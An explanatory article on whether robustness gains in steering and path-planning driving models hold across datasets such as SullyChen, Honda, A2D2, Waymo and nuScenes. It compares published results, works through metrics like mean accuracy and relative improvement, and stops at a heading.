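# Testing Whether Robustness Gains in Driving Models Hold Across Datasets

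## Driving datasets and what a robustness gain means

A driving model is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into something the car can act on, such as a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds. Researchers train these models on recordings of human driving, and the models tend to do worse on images unlike those recordings, such as blurred, dark or foggy ones, or ones from another city. A robustness intervention is a change to the training data, the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) or the architecture, intended to keep the model accurate when its inputs change. A research group usually develops an intervention on a single public dataset and reports higher accuracy on degraded images. This doesn't show that accuracy would also improve on recordings from another car in another place, which researchers can check in several ways.

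### Two driving tasks

The simpler task is to predict a steering angle from a single image. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), uses images from a front-facing camera, and an angle of 0 means straight ahead. Its main network is a small one that Nvidia engineers published in 2016 and that has steered a real car. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predicted angle closer to the one the human driver held when the image was taken. The network has no map or destination, so at a fork in the road the image alone doesn't determine the correct angle. This is one reason recordings of roads without branches suit the task.

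Path planning is a larger task than predicting steering. A planner typically receives images from several cameras around the car, often with readings from LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), plus the car's speed and a route instruction. It returns a series of positions for the car to pass through. As an intermediate step, it may locate other road users and forecast where they will go. Researchers measure steering errors in degrees, but they measure path errors in metres or with a composite score, such as the 0 to 100 PDM score of the NAVSIM benchmark. A gain on one task therefore can't be converted directly into a gain on the other.

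### How a driving dataset comes about

To make a driving dataset, someone fits a car with sensors and drives it around. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that Honda's research institute fitted with three cameras, a 64-channel LiDAR and a logger on the car's internal data network. The logger stored steering angle, speed, throttle, brake pressure and turning rate 100 times a second. Labelling the images with steering angles takes almost no extra work, because the driver's steering supplies the labels and software only has to match each image to the angle logged at the same instant.

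Multi-sensor cars also need calibration. For Audi's dataset, *A2D2*, Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues (2020) photographed checkerboards to measure each lens, aligned the five LiDARs with one another while the car stood still, and then matched edges in the camera images to edges in the laser data. This produced a file giving the position and direction of every sensor. Every image in the dataset comes from the same few lenses on the same roof.

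Labelling objects and behaviour takes human work. Trained labellers drew about 12 million boxes around objects in laser data from Waymo, the self-driving company, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019). At Honda, two annotators labelled each drive, a third merged their work and an in-house expert reviewed it. In a check on ten drives, the third annotator and the expert agreed on 98% of the behaviour labels, although the exact start and end of a manoeuvre remained a matter of judgment. For the nuScenes dataset, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues released in *nuScenes* (2019), annotators labelled two frames per second of recording, according to *OmniScene* (2025). Its thousand 20-second scenes therefore contain 40,000 labelled key frames, the number listed in the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*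 (2021).

SullyChen, at the other end of the scale, is a one-person project. Sully Chen's page, *driving datasets*, provides dashcam images with a steering angle listed beside each file name. It includes a warning never to use software trained on the images to drive a car.

The table lists the relevant datasets. The KITTI figures come from comparisons by Geyer et al. and Sun et al.

| Dataset | Place | Cameras / LiDARs | Size | What the model predicts |
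|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro, California | 1 / 0 | about 63,000 images, plus an older set of about 45,500 | steering angle |
| Honda (HDD) | San Francisco Bay Area | 3 / 1 | 104 hours | steering angle |
| Audi A2D2 | three cities in southern Germany | 6 / 5 | 392,556 unlabelled images across all cameras; 41,277 labelled frames | steering angle |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 / 5 | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | turning rate, in place of steering angle; object boxes |
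| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 6 / 1 | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds; about 1.4 million camera images | object boxes; path |
| nuPlan / NAVSIM | several cities | cameras and LiDAR | — | path |
| KITTI | one city | 4 / 1 | 22 scenes, 1.5 hours | object boxes |

These sizes can understate or overstate how varied the training data is. Waymo's scenes total only 6.4 hours, far less than Honda's 104, but they cover 76 square kilometres, compared with 5 for nuScenes, by the measure that Sun and colleagues use. Researchers also rarely train on a whole dataset. Shen and colleagues cut two training sets from 30 selected Honda videos, one of about 11,000 images and one of about 110,000. They kept about 10,000 images from SullyChen and about 7,500 from A2D2. The A2D2 images all come from the town of Gaimersheim, so the results "on Audi" in that work are results on one town.

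### Corruption, baseline and gain

A corruption is an artificial degradation of an image, applied at a set strength. Shen and colleagues built theirs from nine ingredients: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For the last six they used a simple mixing rule,

new value = α × limit + (1 − α) × old value,

where the limit is normally 0 for a darker image and 255 for a lighter one, and α is the strength. At α = 0.5 a pixel value of 200 becomes 100 in the darker direction and 227.5 in the lighter one. At α = 0 nothing changes.

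The tests fall into four groups. "Clean" means the original images, "single" means one corruption at a time, "combined" means several at once, and "unseen" means effects absent from training, such as simulated fog, snow, frost and motion blur. *AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same four steering datasets, rebuilt these groups with 75 single test cases, 6 combined and 35 unseen, and reported one average per group. The snow in the unseen group is a computer effect added to a picture from the same road and camera as the training images, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model can handle a real winter and no evidence that it can handle a different town.

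The baseline is the same model trained without the intervention, which in AutoJoin means training only on clean images. The gain is the intervention's score minus the baseline's score on the same test data. Both scores change from dataset to dataset, so a larger gain on one dataset can come from a better intervention or just from a weaker baseline.

### Mean accuracy and mean absolute error

Both steering papers score their models by mean accuracy (MA). For a tolerance τ, accuracy is the share of predictions that miss the true angle by less than τ:

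acc(τ) = (number of predictions with |predicted − true| < τ) / n

Here n is the number of test images. MA is the average of acc(τ) over six tolerances: 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees. Shen and colleagues describe these tolerances as "empirically selected", so they have no special meaning for safety. Villarreal and colleagues report both MA and mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the predicted and true values. Lower MAE is better, so an improvement is a negative gain.

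Take five invented predictions, in degrees:

| Image | True | Predicted | Error | Tolerances met, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | −4 | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 25 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| E | −60 | −20 | 40 | 1 |

One of the five is within 1.5 degrees, two are within 3, three within 7.5, four within 15, four within 30 and all five within 75. The six accuracies are therefore 20, 40, 60, 80, 80 and 100%, which average 63.3%. Counting along the rows gives the same average, since 19 of the 30 tolerances are met. The MAE is 61 / 5 = 12.2 degrees.

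MA counts the tolerances that each image's error meets, so a large correction on a sharp bend can raise it by the same amount as a slight one on a straight road. Suppose an intervention cuts the error on image E from 40 to 25 degrees. E meets one more tolerance, MA rises to 66.7%, and MAE falls from 12.2 to 9.2. If E is unchanged and the error on B instead falls from 2 degrees to 1.4, MA also rises to 66.7%, but MAE falls only to 12.08. If the error on E falls from 40 to just 32 degrees, MA does not change.

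The scale is also more lenient than it looks. A model that is off by 10 degrees on every image meets half of the tolerances and scores 50%. On a dataset where the true angle is within 1.5 degrees of zero in 90% of the images, a model that always predicts zero scores at least 90% without using the images.

### Why a gain can belong to one dataset

Every dataset has its own conditions that a model can come to depend on, and an intervention tuned on one dataset may be correcting for those conditions. The most obvious is the camera. Waymo's front camera covers about 50 degrees horizontally, Audi's front-centre camera 60 and Honda's centre camera 80, so the same bend fills a different part of the picture in each, and a given amount of blur or distortion hides a different amount of road. Roads differ too. SullyChen has long stretches without a junction, and Sun and colleagues found a "pronounced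 domain gap" (a difference that hurts models moved from one place to the other) between areas within their own dataset. Labels also differ. A steering-wheel angle depends on the steering gear of the car that recorded it, and Waymo supplies no steering angle, so Shen and colleagues trained on the car's turning rate there, scaled up to a similar range. A tolerance of 1.5 on that scale is therefore not 1.5 degrees of steering wheel. Weather and light vary as well. A2D2 contains only daytime driving, though with some rain, whereas 79 of Waymo's 798 training scenes are at night. Training on artificially darkened images could plausibly help a model that has never seen the dark and add little for one that has. The mix of manoeuvres matters for the scoring reason given above. Left and right turns together make up just under 5% of the frames in Honda's test recordings, so an intervention that helps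 only on turns would barely change an average over Honda, but would have a much larger effect on an average over a winding road.

Any of these could produce a real, repeatable gain that disappears somewhere else. None of them requires a mistake by the researchers.

### Three meanings of "it works on several datasets"

The phrase can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

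The retraining claim is that the method helps when a new model is trained with it on each dataset. Replication across datasets tests this by training and testing one model on SullyChen, another on Honda, and so on, and comparing each with a baseline trained on the same data. Shen and colleagues did this with four datasets to show that the method "does not overfit a particular dataset". The design can support that claim about the method, but it can't show whether any single trained model stays robust on other datasets, because each model was tested only on the dataset it was trained on.

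The settings claim, which is stronger, is that the method helps on a new dataset with the same settings as before (corruption strengths, loss weights and procedure). Testing it requires choosing the settings on one dataset (the tuning dataset) and freezing them before training on another. Replication with settings adjusted for each dataset does not count. AutoJoin, for example, weights steering ten times as much as image repair in its loss for three of the datasets, but reverses the ratio for Waymo. The settings claim is probably the one that matters most to someone with a new fleet of cars and no budget for more tuning.

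The weights claim concerns the trained model itself. To test it, the researcher trains a model on one dataset and runs it, without retraining, on a held-out dataset that was not used for training or choosing settings. This test, called cross-dataset transfer, still needs a baseline model trained and tested on the same datasets. If the model with the intervention loses 20 points on the new dataset and the baseline loses 30 from the same starting score, the intervention has a gain of 10 points.

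A geographic split tests a milder version of the weights claim, in which the places are new but the camera, car and labelling rules stay the same. A2D2 allows this because its recordings come from separate cities. *SSIL* (2023), a study of steering models, used such a split, training on Gaimersheim and Ingolstadt and testing on Munich. If a model fails in the new city, the camera is probably not the cause. If it fails on a different dataset, the camera, roads, labels and weather have all changed, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these caused the failure. Some researchers therefore change one driving condition at a time and keep the rest fixed.

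## Repeating the same method on several datasets

The most direct way to check whether a robustness intervention depends on one dataset is to train and test it again on others. Shen and colleagues did this for their steering method on four datasets, and Villarreal and colleagues did it for AutoJoin on the same four. They also retrained Shen's method for comparison, so it has two sets of published results, which differ widely on A2D2.

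### Training on the worst corruption strengths

Shen's method starts from the nine basic corruptions, on the expectation that a model trained on them will also handle mixtures of them and effects, such as snow, that resemble a mixture. Choosing the strength of each corruption is difficult because a blur width and a shift in red have no common scale, and evenly spaced settings can produce images that hardly differ.

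To put all nine on one scale, Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far apart two sets of images are. An image-recognition network called InceptionV3, trained beforehand on ordinary photographs, turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its content. Each set of images then has a mean list μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

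FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two sets have the same mean and covariance, the FID is 0. Here one set is the clean dataset and the other is a corrupted copy of it. Shen and colleagues consider values below 50 more typical of real driving.

For each corruption, they made copies of the dataset at ten candidate strengths, or ten in each direction for the colour shifts. They measured each copy's FID and tested a model trained only on clean images on that copy to get its mean accuracy (MA). They then kept five strengths, spaced more closely where accuracy falls quickly as FID rises. Accuracy was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

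Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round, the software tests the current model on every strength of each corruption and picks the strength with the lowest accuracy. The nine corrupted copies picked this way join the clean dataset, and the model trains on all ten for a set number of epochs (passes through the data). The next round repeats the test, since the model's weak spots may have moved. In symbols, the procedure aims at

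max over θ of min over p of MA(θ, U_p),

where θ is the model's weights, p is the choice of strengths and U_p is the merged training data.

Accuracy isn't always lowest at the highest strength. *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, lists individual scores for a model trained only on clean images. Its accuracy under lens distortion is 57.7% at the third strength, 48.8% at the fourth and 49.2% at the fifth, so a model with these scores would train on the fourth.

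After the last round, the model trains only on clean images to recover any accuracy it lost on them. This stage ends early if combined accuracy on clean and corrupted validation images starts to fall. The final version of the method also gives the network a Fourier transform of the image, which separates fine detail from smooth areas and so helps with blur and noise. Shen and colleagues call the training "gradient-free" because it searches a short list of corruption strengths without computing a corruption's derivative, which is hard to obtain for lens distortion.

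### Gains on five training sets

Shen and colleagues used four datasets, one of them (Honda) at two sizes, for a total of five training sets. All the models in this comparison use the small Nvidia network. The table gives the average gain in each test group. The last column gives the single-corruption gain of AugMix, an older method that layers randomly chosen alterations on each training image.

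| Training set | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen | AugMix, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 1.46 | 22.87 | 22.12 | 13.51 | 15.01 |
| Audi | 5.98 | 48.50 | 62.38 | 32.71 | 32.22 |
| Honda10k | 2.48 | 13.51 | 17.98 | 6.70 | 10.94 |
| Honda100k | −2.55 | 19.88 | 48.60 | 18.29 | 14.08 |
| Waymo | 20.34 | 26.76 | 18.24 | 31.12 | 23.30 |

An "average improvement" in accuracy could mean percentage points or a percentage of the baseline. For SullyChen, the individual scores in the earlier version by Shen and colleagues show that it means percentage points. Over the 75 single-corruption cases, the baseline averages 65.5% and the method 86.2%, a difference of 20.7 points, which matches the reported improvement of 20.74. The figures for the other datasets are presumably in points too.

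The method helped on corrupted images each time a new model was trained with it, which is decent evidence for the retraining claim. The size of the gain is much less consistent. The single-corruption gain on Audi is 3.6 times the gain on Honda10k. Even for SullyChen alone, the paper gives two figures, 22.87 in its comparison of datasets and 23.92 in its comparison of methods.

Much of the variation probably comes from the datasets and their baselines. AugMix works quite differently from Shen's method, but the five training sets rank in the same order by single-corruption gain under both, from Audi down to Honda10k. Shen's method has a larger single-corruption gain than AugMix on all five sets, by 2.57 to 16.28 points, and that comparison is better evidence about the method than the raw gains are.

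On Waymo, accuracy rose by 26.76 points on single corruptions, the second-largest gain in the table, but it also rose by 20.34 points on clean images, so most of the improvement was not specific to corrupted images. Subtracting the clean gain from the single-corruption gain shows how much the method reduced the drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. This reduction was 6.42 points on Waymo, the smallest of the five, compared with 42.52 on Audi and 21.41 on SullyChen.

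The two Honda rows differ mainly in the number of images, by a factor of about ten. The combined-corruption gain rises from 17.98 to 48.60 points, and the clean result changes sign. Dataset size could therefore partly explain differences between datasets in this table. The loss of 2.55 points on clean images also matters to anyone whose cars mostly drive in good visibility. The loss would have been 7.40 points without the final stage on clean images, and AugMix lost 11.41.

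### AutoJoin's denoising decoder

Villarreal and colleagues designed AutoJoin to be simpler and faster than Shen's method. Shen's method builds its corrupted datasets before training, tests the model on them in every round, and trains on ten copies of the data. AutoJoin corrupts images during training and uses each image once per epoch. On the Honda dataset, an epoch took 131 seconds on average with AutoJoin and 785 with Shen's method.

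The steering network in AutoJoin has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a compact set of features, and a short final part turns those features into a steering angle. In the Nvidia network the encoder is the first seven layers and the final part is the last two. AutoJoin attaches a third part, a five-layer decoder, which tries to rebuild the clean image from the features of the corrupted one. The loss adds the two errors:

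L = λ₁ × (image error) + λ₂ × (steering error).

The image error is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the clean original, and the steering error is the absolute difference between the predicted and true angles. Because both errors train the same encoder, its features have to preserve the scene while leaving out the corruption. The decoder is removed after training, so it adds no computing time in the car.

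The corruptions are the same nine as before, counted as 15 because each colour shift can go lighter or darker. Each image gets one of the 15 at a random strength between 0 and a ceiling. The ceiling starts at 0, so the first images are clean, and it rises by a tenth of the full range after each epoch in which the loss improves. The model therefore trains on strengths throughout the range, whereas Shen's method uses five fixed strengths.

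AutoJoin and Shen's method differ most on the combined test group. Neither method trains on images with several corruptions at once. All figures in the table are MA in per cent and come from Villarreal and colleagues, who retrained the baseline and Shen's method themselves.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline | Shen's method | AutoJoin | AutoJoin minus Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | Nvidia | 38.50 | 53.74 | 64.67 | +10.93 |
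| A2D2 | Nvidia | 43.05 | 67.40 | 79.12 | +11.72 |
| Honda | ResNet-50 | 55.01 | 70.53 | 70.70 | +0.17 |
| Waymo | ResNet-50 | 45.66 | 61.67 | 58.74 | −2.93 |
| Waymo, AutoJoin-Fuse | ResNet-50 | 45.66 | 61.67 | 63.48 | +1.81 |

AutoJoin clearly improves on the baseline on all four datasets, by between 13.08 points on Waymo and 36.07 on A2D2. It also beats Shen's method by about 11 points on SullyChen and A2D2, but has no advantage over it on Waymo or Honda. On Honda the two methods are level in MA, and AutoJoin has a worse mean absolute error (MAE), at 14.56 against 13.20. A reader who saw only the SullyChen and A2D2 results would wrongly expect a similar advantage over Shen's method on the other two datasets.

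AutoJoin-Fuse is a variant for Waymo that averages groups of three corrupted images into one. Villarreal and colleagues introduced it after finding during testing that Waymo behaved differently from the other datasets. Its results show that a small change could recover the lost performance on Waymo, but they don't come from the same method that performed best on SullyChen.

The same pattern is weaker in other test groups. AutoJoin's advantage on unseen corruptions is 3.37 points on SullyChen, 5.01 on A2D2, 4.01 on Honda and 0.24 on Waymo. Honda is closer to SullyChen and A2D2 here than to Waymo, so the near-tie on Honda under combined corruptions doesn't hold for every test on that dataset.

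With only six combined test cases, chance could account for part of these differences. Neither team reports the spread over repeated training runs, but Villarreal and colleagues also trained three variants of AutoJoin with slightly different rules for sampling corruptions. One doesn't guarantee that all 15 corruptions appear, another uses Shen's five fixed strengths, and the third makes both changes. Together with the original, they give a rough idea of how much the result varies. The four combined scores range from 78.20 to 79.12% on A2D2 and from 61.97 to 67.72% on SullyChen, all well above Shen's method. On Honda they range from 65.49 to 75.16%, on both sides of Shen's 70.53%, so a difference of 0.17 points there is not meaningful. On Waymo they range from 54.80 to 61.04%, all below Shen's method.

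The decoder, AutoJoin's new idea, accounts for little of its advantage on SullyChen. Without the decoder, the combined score is 62.96%, still 9.22 points above Shen's method, and including it adds another 1.71 points. Keeping the decoder but using Shen's corruption strengths and dropping the guarantee on corruptions gives 61.97%. No single component in these tests accounts for the 10.93-point advantage, so it is hard to predict from the design alone where else the advantage would appear.

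### Dataset and network change together

In the AutoJoin table, AutoJoin's advantage over Shen's method is large on SullyChen and A2D2 and absent on Honda and Waymo. But Villarreal and colleagues used the small Nvidia network on the first two datasets and ResNet-50, a much deeper network designed for image recognition, on the other two. Because the network changed along with the dataset, the results can't separate their effects. AutoJoin's advantage may be specific to some datasets or to small networks, which perhaps benefit more from the decoder's additional training signal.

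There is direct evidence that the network matters. Shen and colleagues trained three networks on the same Honda images, with these average gains over each network's own baseline:

| Network, all on Honda | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.48 | 13.51 | 17.98 | 6.70 |
| Comma.ai | 0.36 | 15.68 | 0.74 | 12.15 |
| ResNet-152 | −0.96 | 5.19 | 8.02 | 5.33 |

On the same dataset, the gain still varies between networks, by a factor of three for single corruptions and 24 for combined ones. The Comma.ai network, also designed for steering, has the largest gain on single corruptions and almost none on combined ones. Shen and colleagues attribute ResNet-152's smaller gains to its already good baseline.

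Deep networks may not always gain less. When Villarreal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Honda with Shen's method, the single-corruption gain was 19.96 points (from 73.12% to 93.08%), larger than the gain of any network in the table. But the two experiments may also differ in the number of images and the length of training, so comparing them doesn't establish how depth affects the gain.

Training both networks on all four datasets would separate the two explanations. This would take eight baselines, eight AutoJoin models and eight models trained with Shen's method, and the published results cover half of these. If AutoJoin's advantage over Shen's method stayed near 11 points on Honda and Waymo with the Nvidia network, the network would be the likely cause. If the advantage vanished there too, the cause would be the datasets or something else that comes with them, such as their size.

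Shen's comparison of datasets is cleaner in this respect because it uses the same network in every row. But the datasets differ in many ways at once, and only the Honda pair comes close to isolating a cause.

### Honda and Waymo as test cases

A replication is convincing only if the dataset is a fair test of the same task. The Honda and Waymo datasets may not meet this condition.

Shen and colleagues picked the 30 Honda videos from a collection of more than 100 as the ones "most suitable for learning to steer". That is understandable, given the problem with forks in the road, but they publish no rule for the choice. This selection probably makes Honda resemble SullyChen more than the full recordings would. It needn't favour the method over the baseline, since both train on the same videos, but it narrows the range of driving that the Honda result covers.

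Waymo has no steering angles, so Shen and colleagues listed it in the earlier version among the datasets that don't suit the task. In the final version they used the turning rate instead, which depends on speed as well as on the road. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 10 metres per second turns at about 11.5 degrees per second, and a car at half that speed turns at half that rate. A single image shows the bend but gives few clues to the speed, so some of the error on Waymo is unavoidable for any model that takes one image at a time.

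The scores from Villarreal and colleagues fit this. On clean Waymo images, the baseline reaches 61.83% and AutoJoin-Fuse 65.07%, and every other method scores between the two or slightly below the baseline. On SullyChen, the baseline reaches 86.19%. Corruption also does little harm on Waymo once a model has had robustness training. Shen's method, for example, scores 64.77% on clean images, 64.07% on single corruptions and 63.93% on unseen ones. This could be robustness, but it could also be that the model makes little use of the image, so degrading the image barely changes its predictions.

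Another result makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Villarreal and colleagues tried adding a loss term that penalizes steering errors on the decoder's rebuilt image. With a heavy weight on that term, the Waymo model scored 67.70% in MA and 18.00 in MAE on clean images, combined corruptions and unseen corruptions alike. This was their best Waymo result. A network that returns the same value for every image would also produce identical scores, and if that happened, a constant prediction beats every other method in the Waymo comparison. However, the score on single corruptions is slightly different, at 66.68%, and the identical scores could also come from an error in copying numbers into the table. Scoring a constant prediction on the same test images would show which happened. Until someone does that, the Waymo results are weak evidence for or against either method.

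### The Audi gain and its rerun

Shen's method had its most impressive result on A2D2, an average gain of 48.50 points on single corruptions. When Villarreal and colleagues trained the method again on A2D2 with the same Nvidia network, it scored 78.84% against a baseline of 61.51%, a gain of 17.33 points. The next table compares the gains Shen and colleagues reported with those calculated from Villarreal and colleagues' scores.

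| Method and test group | SullyChen, first report | SullyChen, rerun | A2D2, first report | A2D2, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen's method, clean | 1.46 | 1.16 | 5.98 | 2.50 |
| Shen's method, single | 22.87 | 18.52 | 48.50 | 17.33 |
| Shen's method, combined | 22.12 | 15.24 | 62.38 | 24.35 |
| Shen's method, unseen | 13.51 | 11.11 | 32.71 | 15.89 |
| AugMix, single | 15.01 | 13.27 | 32.22 | 12.43 |

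On SullyChen, the rerun gains are lower than those Shen and colleagues first reported, by amounts that ordinary variation between two laboratories' set-ups might explain. In every group on A2D2, the rerun gains are less than half of those first reported. The method looks exceptionally useful on A2D2 in the first report, but in the rerun its single-corruption gain there is slightly smaller than on SullyChen.

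A misreading of the unit can't explain the whole discrepancy. Even if the 48.50 for Audi is a percentage of the baseline, unlike the SullyChen figure, the rerun gain expressed the same way is only 28%. Shen and colleagues also report a mean corruption error, which is the method's error as a percentage of the baseline's and doesn't depend on how they express the gain. For Audi it is 10.27%, meaning that the method removed about nine-tenths of the baseline's error. The average scores in the rerun imply that about 55% of the error remained. The two calculations average the cases a little differently, but not enough to explain the difference between 10% and 55%.

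If the gains are in points, the original and the rerun must have had different baselines. The rerun's baseline of 61.51% is only 38.49 points below 100%, so it couldn't gain 48.50 points. The original baseline must have averaged 51.5% or less. The trained models must also have differed, because the original model had about a tenth of its baseline's error, which puts it at roughly 90% or higher, compared with 78.84% in the rerun.

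Several things could have caused this:

- Training length. Shen and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 epochs and Villarreal and colleagues trained every model for 500. The earlier version allowed up to 4,000. Longer training could make a baseline fit clean images so closely that it does worse on corrupted ones, while giving the robust model more time to improve.
- The images. The original experiment divided its Gaimersheim images at random into training and test sets. Another selection from A2D2, or another random split, could be harder.
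- The steering values. A change in how the software reads, scales or matches the angles would shift every MA score.
- The test images. In the rebuilt test sets, small differences in image size or in the order of processing steps could change how much damage a given strength does.
- Chance. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end at different scores. In the earlier version, Shen and colleagues explicitly assumed that training is stable for the same data and settings.
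- A mistake in either set of experiments or tables.

Three facts help narrow down the cause of the gap. The earlier version reported a gain of 45.78 points on Audi before the method had its Fourier input or its final stage on clean images, so an error in reproducing either addition in the rerun would not explain the gap. Yu Shen is an author of both papers, which makes a basic misunderstanding of the method less likely. The AugMix gain on A2D2 also shrank, from 32.22 to 12.43 points, in nearly the same proportion as the gain of Shen's method did. A fault confined to the rerun of Shen's method wouldn't affect AugMix, so at least part of the cause probably lies in something both methods share, such as the baseline, the images or the length of training. The published details are not enough to tell which.

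Whatever the cause, two teams with an author in common reported gains 31 points apart using the same dataset, network and method. In Shen's table, the datasets with the largest and smallest single-corruption gains differ by 35 points. A difference of that size therefore can't be attributed to the datasets without first ruling out differences in set-up.

### Path planners in 2025 and 2026

Research has largely moved from predicting steering angles to planning paths, and papers on planners often report results on several datasets. Those results may not measure robustness. *DIVER* (2025), for example, evaluates its planner on nuScenes, NAVSIM and the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, but its rain, snow and fog tests use only corrupted nuScenes images.

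In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) repeated a robustness test on two datasets. Their method, P²-TTA, uses test-time adaptation, which means it adjusts an already trained planner during use, without labels. The team took the released weights of existing planners and compared each planner with and without the adjustment.

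At each step the method computes two errors. The first is the entropy of the planner's detections. For a detection with confidence q this is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at 0.5, so reducing it pushes the planner towards firm decisions. Those decisions can be wrong, so the method also uses an earlier camera frame to get the planner's prediction of where the car should be now, and takes the squared distance to its actual position as the second error. A small update then lowers the sum of the two errors by changing only the scale and shift settings of some normalisation layers, about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters in the planner UniAD. The method limits how far these settings can drift from their recent average, and cancels the update if the position error hasn't fallen.

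Fang and colleagues report a recovery rate, the share of the damage from corruption that the method undoes:

recovery = (corrupted error − adapted error) / (corrupted error − clean error).

On nuScenes, strong noise raises UniAD's average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduces it to 1.25. Adaptation therefore removes 0.13 of the 0.44 metres of added error, or 29.5%. The same formula applies to the PDM score on NAVSIM, where a higher score is better.

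| Under the strongest Gaussian noise | nuScenes, path error | nuScenes, collision rate | NAVSIM, PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planners | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean recovery | 36.4% | 30.0% | 9.3% |
| Lowest and highest | 15.0% to 94.8% | 12.5% to 45.5% | 1.6% to 30.0% |
| DiffusionDrive, tested on both | 15.0% | 28.6% | 8.1% |

Every planner improves on both datasets, and each result is an average over three random seeds, which is more than the steering papers report. But the mean recovery on NAVSIM is less than a third of that on nuScenes, and a single planner raises the mean on each dataset. On nuScenes, CoIRL-AD recovers 94.8%, though its path error had risen by only 2 centimetres, and the mean without it is 24.7%. On NAVSIM, DriveVLA-W0 recovers 30.0%, and the mean without it is 5.9%.

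As with AutoJoin, more than the dataset changes. Only DiffusionDrive appears in both sets of planners, and even its two tests use different metrics. The nuScenes path error is the distance from the human driver's route, while NAVSIM's PDM score combines safety, progress and comfort. The procedure also differs. On nuScenes, small updates build up over a whole scene, so the planner has up to 20 seconds to adjust. On NAVSIM, the planner gets one update from three observations before Fang and colleagues score its plan and restore its original weights. They note this difference. A single update should recover less on any dataset.

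The path error may also suit this method especially well. In recorded data, the car's actual position is where the human drove it, so the method nudges the planner towards the human's recent path. The nuScenes score then measures how close the plan is to the human's path over the next few seconds. Fang and colleagues use only past positions, so no test answers leak into the adaptation, but a score based on safety and progress would reward this kind of correction less directly.

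Resetting the weights after every update on nuScenes would make the comparison fairer, since it would match the NAVSIM procedure and show how much of the gap comes from accumulated updates. Running the fog, snow and brightness tests on NAVSIM would also help, because the main comparison includes them only for nuScenes. Mean recovery of path error on nuScenes ranges from 57.6% in fog to 24.7% under brightness changes, so a result for Gaussian noise on NAVSIM is weak evidence of how the method would perform there in fog.

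## How large percentage improvements arise

On clean A2D2 images, Shen's method scores 80.50% in mean accuracy (MA) and AutoJoin scores 84.70%. Villarreal and colleagues describe this as a "168% performance increase". Their arithmetic is right, but the figure measures something other than the rise from 80.50 to 84.70. Papers on driving models turn pairs of scores into percentages in at least five ways, often without naming the one they use.

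### One result in five forms

Let b be the baseline's accuracy in per cent and m the accuracy of the model with the intervention. The errors are then 100 − b and 100 − m. For MA, the error is the share of tolerances that the predictions miss. Three measures need only these two scores:

point difference = m − b

relative improvement = (m − b) / b

relative error reduction = (m − b) / (100 − b)

The fourth compares two methods, with scores m₁ and m₂, by their gains over the same baseline:

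ratio of gains = (m₂ − b) / (m₁ − b)

The fifth, mean corruption error (mCE), comes from image classification, where Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it a standard measure. For each corruption c, it adds up the model's errors E over all strengths s and divides by the sum of a reference model's errors B. It then averages the results over the corruptions:

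mCE = average over c of [ Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ B(s, c) ]

At 100%, the model makes as many errors as the reference, and lower is better. An early version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), divides by the errors of a fixed network to adjust for some corruptions being much harder than others. That network was AlexNet, an early image-recognition model. Shen and colleagues divide by the errors of their own baseline instead, which fits the general form of the measure in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023).

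The baseline scores 78.00% on clean A2D2 images. With a single test case, mCE is one error divided by another, so all five measures apply to this result.

| Clean A2D2 images | Shen over baseline | AutoJoin over baseline | AutoJoin over Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point difference | 2.50 | 6.70 | 4.20 |
| Relative improvement | 3.2% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Relative error reduction | 11.4% | 30.5% | 21.5% |
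| Error as a share of the reference's (mCE) | 88.6% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Ratio of gains | — | — | 2.68 |

AutoJoin therefore leads Shen's method by 4.2 points, which is a 5.2% relative increase in accuracy or 21.5% fewer misses. The 168% comes from the last row, where AutoJoin's gain of 6.70 points is 168% larger than the other method's gain of 2.50. A lead of 4.2 points means that AutoJoin meets one more of the six tolerances on about one image in four.

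The same point difference can also give very different percentages. On clean Honda images, Shen's method raises MA from 92.87% to 97.07%, another 4.20-point gain. This removes 58.9% of the misses because the baseline had few.

### The 168% and the 300%

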